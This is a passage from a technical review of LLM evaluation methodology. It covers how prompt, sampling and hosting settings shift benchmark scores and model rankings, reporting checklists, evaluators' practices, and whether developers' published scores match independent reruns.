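The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the rerun, the three models scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.5 points higher than the model they were trained from on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks. FastCuRL is closer to qualifying than they suggest, because its gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is a little over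 twice the standard error from run-to-run variation.

Other published gains held up. Training on written reasoning from larger models raised accuracy on every benchmark for most of the models tested. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the Qwen model it started from. An 18-point difference is easy to confirm even on a test with only 30 problems.

Small benchmarks cause the same problem for larger models. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared leading closed and open-weight reasoning models. The team wrote or collected new questions to avoid ones the models might have seen in training, which kept the question sets small. The set from college courses, for example, had 41 questions. The team ran every question four times, mostly through the developers' official APIs, but many of the error bars were still wide. They concluded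 that reliable evaluation on hard questions is difficult at moderate cost.

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points across four reproduced benchmarks, and that whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the type of task. On MatSciBench, a test of materials science, o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without. The paper recommends publishing a range of scores over reasonable settings instead of a single number.

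### How often a ranking flips

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how often changing the settings reverses the order of two models. They compared three ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families) on five safety-related benchmarks. They varied the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the score came from written answers or from the probabilities of the answer options. Four benchmarks had 48 combinations of settings and the fifth had 12, giving 612 scores across the three models.

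For each pair of models, they counted the combinations in which A scored higher ($N_A$) and those in which B did ($N_B$). The flip rate is the share of combinations that go against the more common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{\text{number of combinations}}$$

The rate is 0% if the same model never loses, and it reaches its maximum of 50% when the combinations split evenly between the two models. The table gives the rate for the least stable pair on each benchmark.

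| Benchmark | What it tests | Flip rate | Flip rate, written answers only | Orders of the three models seen (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 47.9% | 36.1% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 43.8% | 25.0% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | hate speech | 35.4% | 36.1% | 5 |
| XSTest | needless refusals | 29.2% | 36.1% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25.0% | not applicable | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 combinations of settings (47.9%) favored one model of the pair, so an evaluator who wanted either model to win could have chosen from many defensible combinations. On XSTest, each of the six possible rankings of the three models occurred under at least one combination. When Li and colleagues removed the less standard options (step-by-step prompts and a temperature of 0.7), the TruthfulQA share fell to 40.7%, and five of the six rankings still occurred on XSTest.

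These rates don't show how often published rankings are wrong. Each is the highest of three pairs, and the count treats a lead of one question the same as a lead of 50. Two models of nearly equal ability would each lead about half the time under almost any set of conditions. This probably explains why Li and colleagues saw so many reversals while Pape and colleagues, whose models were mostly far apart, saw only one in 20 comparisons. Pape and colleagues also changed only the engine. The models in *SafetyRepro* were small, compressed to 4 bits and not trained to reason, so the rates can't be applied to comparisons of leading reasoning models.

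Scores copied from different sources may not be comparable, even for the same model and benchmark. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. One package compares the probabilities of complete answers and another compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, so they measure different things under the same benchmark name.

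### Identical settings or recommended settings

An evaluator can give all models identical settings, or run each model with its developer's recommended settings under a common rule for cost and limits.

| Choice | Identical settings | Recommended settings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, extractor and grader | same | same |
| Retries, counting rule and number of runs | same | same |
| Chat format | same text for every model | each model's own format |
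| Temperature and top-p | same values | developer's recommendation |
| Reasoning | same budget in tokens | effort level chosen by one rule, such as the highest available |
| Completion limit | same number of tokens | enough for nearly all responses to finish, or a cap on cost |

Testing models with identical settings shows how they differ under one set of conditions. This suits comparisons between closely related models, such as an open-weight model before and after extra training, where the evaluator wants nothing else to change. Testing each model with its recommended settings shows how well it works when used as intended, which is what most readers want to know from a leaderboard. Verma makes the same distinction for prompts and notes that neither design can show that a difference in architecture caused a difference in score.

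Closed models often can't be run with the same settings as the models they are compared with. Several Claude models accept only a temperature of 1.0, while Zhu and Zhang found a provider that rejected zero and accepted only 0.6, so no single temperature works for both. Effort levels can't be matched reliably either, because "high" can mean a different amount of reasoning for each developer. The provider also controls the chat format, engine, number format and hardware.

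Some settings can't be held equal across models even when an API accepts them. In the same probes, one service exceeded its documented hard limit on completion tokens 39-fold because reasoning was on by default.

Developers can recommend settings that happen to do well on popular benchmarks, and evaluators who search for each model's best settings on the test questions will overstate its accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. It is safer to take the values from the developer's documentation before the first run and leave them unchanged.

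A cost limit also needs a definition of cost. A closed model has a list price, but the cost of a self-hosted model depends on how busy the GPU is. Verma assumed a price of \$4 an hour for one NVIDIA H100 and estimated that the cost per million output tokens ranged from \$7.96 when the GPU handled one request at a time to \$0.063 when it continuously processed many together. An evaluator who counts self-hosting costs could therefore make the same open model look expensive or very cheap. Using a named provider's list price avoids this problem if the provider serves the same version of the model that the evaluator tested.

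When comparing agents, evaluators also have to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A simple common scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough to compare models, but measuring the best available performance requires products such as Claude Code.

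If the budget allows, testing the open model with both the closed model's settings and its own recommended settings answers much of the objection to using either alone. For example, the closed model may only run at temperature 1.0, while the open model's developer recommends 0.6. If the open model wins at both temperatures or loses at both, the difference in temperature can't explain the ranking.

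### What to record

Three recent sets of reporting advice overlap a great deal, but each has gaps that the others fill.

Pape and colleagues give separate advice for each type of access. For a self-hosted model, researchers should report the engine and its version, the exact weights and number format, the hardware, the decoding settings, how they handled the chat template, and any optimizations. For a managed API, they should report the provider, model identifier, date, all parameters, and any fingerprint the service returns. They should repeat important evaluations because the service can change. For a router, they should also report the routing policy, which provider handled each request, and whether the router could retry or switch providers.

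Verma organizes a preflight checklist by stage: what the evaluator tested, how the software generated the responses, how the responses were scored, and what conclusion the results support. The evaluator should create the record before the run, because a record made afterwards can omit the setting that changed the score. Verma also wants someone to read a sample of correct, incorrect and unreadable responses before accepting the average. Many of the checklist's fields, such as the attention backend and cache state, are available only for self-hosted models.

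Zhu and Zhang give a checklist for people who use shared APIs. Evaluators should report the model name they requested and the one the service returned, as well as the tested behavior of each important parameter, because documentation contradicted Zhu and Zhang's measurements four times. They should also report excluded runs and measured noise, and write "unmeasured" for any unknown field instead of leaving it out. Zhu and Zhang set their own stability thresholds without a pilot. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that the judge could never meet those thresholds.

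The table combines the three lists and fills them in from two published records. The closed model is GPT-4.1, as Zhu and Zhang tested it in their ranking experiment. The open model is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in the reference version that Artificial Analysis hosts itself and describes in its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*.

| Field | Closed: GPT-4.1 | Open: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
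| Model identifier | gpt-4.1; every response named the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, weights revision 1bae0e1 |
| Date | two days in 2026, about 24 hours apart | given with each result |
| Provider | OpenAI | self-hosted on four NVIDIA GB200 GPUs |
| Engine | hidden; 19 different fingerprints in one day | vLLM 0.31.0, with weights in 4-bit and 8-bit formats |
| Parameters sent | temperature 0, fixed seed, JSON mode | temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, maximum reasoning effort |
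| Parameters confirmed | test requests before the run | unmeasured |
| Completion limit | 256 tokens | maximum supported, within a context of 458,752 tokens |
| Truncation rate | no answers lost; all replies were readable | unmeasured |
| Extractor | JSON parser that requires all ten items exactly once | tool-call checker and answer matcher |
| Failed requests | 0 of 1,000 | not given |
| Retries | none for unreadable replies | not given |
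| Runs | 10 | 3, 10 or 25, depending on the benchmark |
| Per-question results | log of every request and response | not given |
| Excluded runs | two aborted attempts, with 238 and 618 requests | not given |

The records come from different tests, so they can't be used to compare the two models. The GPT-4.1 record thoroughly documents everything visible from outside, but nobody outside OpenAI could rebuild the system that produced it. Another laboratory could use the DeepSeek record to set up nearly the same system, but couldn't tell how many requests failed. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning phase, so a record for a closed reasoning model would also need the effort level and the number of reasoning tokens.

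### Practice at Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

Two of the best-known independent evaluators both use something close to the recommended-settings design.

| | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | the API's default | the developer's recommendation; otherwise 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others |
| Completion limit | not given | the maximum allowed for reasoning models, 16,384 tokens for others |
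| Prompt | step-by-step instruction, no examples, empty system prompt | instructions without examples |
| Runs | 16 on GPQA Diamond and its AIME set, 8 on MATH Level 5 | 1 to 5 in its main index |
| Responses | public logs for most of its own benchmarks | publishes prompts and methods |

Artificial Analysis applies the same rules to every model, but those rules set a separate token limit, and often a separate temperature, for each reasoning model. This is a sensible way to compare closed and open models, although it does not match Artificial Analysis's stated principle of testing all models "under identical conditions".

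Epoch AI relies on API defaults, which is simple and works for models that reject other values. But for an open-weight model, the hosting company may set the default, so two providers could run the same model at different temperatures.

Epoch AI's public logs contain the prompt, response and score for every question, the data needed for a paired comparison. Its main charts show error bars of one standard error either way, which contain the true value only about 68% of the time. If two models have equal standard errors and their bars just touch, a gap at least that large would occur about 16% of the time in an unpaired comparison even if the models were equally accurate.

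Several tests in Artificial Analysis's main index are small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a single run scoring 50% would have a standard error of 6.2 points. The hard subset of CritPt, a physics benchmark, has 40 problems, so the standard error at the same score would be 7.9 points. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench three times and the CritPt subset five times, which removes only part of that error. A single run of HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, has a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

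Artificial Analysis calculates the 95% intervals for its endpoint index from the variation between runs alone. This is appropriate because the index measures whether a provider matches the reference on a fixed set of questions, not how good the model is in general. For the same reason, a set of just 25 long-document questions can be useful. The company recently raised the number of runs on that set from 10 to 25 to narrow the intervals. If an endpoint has several runs from the same date, the index uses the one with the fewest errors, which could slightly favor the providers.

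### Whether developers' own scores hold up

Developers' published results could differ widely from independent ones because so many settings can change a score. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
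| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference exceeded one standard error, and the smallest p-value was 0.32. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

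This is good evidence against widespread exaggeration. It also shows that competent teams with different prompts and temperatures can get nearly the same score, at least for leading models on a short multiple-choice test. The failures that lowered scores by tens of points elsewhere mostly involved small models, tight token limits, rigid extractors or faulty third-party hosting.

The check could still have missed a small bias. Epoch AI's standard errors of two to three points include the error from the choice of questions, but the developers used the same 198 questions, so most of that error should cancel when the scores are compared. Six of the seven scores reported by the developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. The developers may have used slightly better settings or published a favorable run, or the difference could be due to chance.

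Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI attributes the 10-point gap to different evaluation settings but couldn't identify which, because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

GPQA Diamond is one of the easier benchmarks to reproduce, and Epoch AI now calls it "clearly saturated". Developers increasingly quote results on agent benchmarks, where differences in the scaffold, tools and computing environment can also change a model's score.
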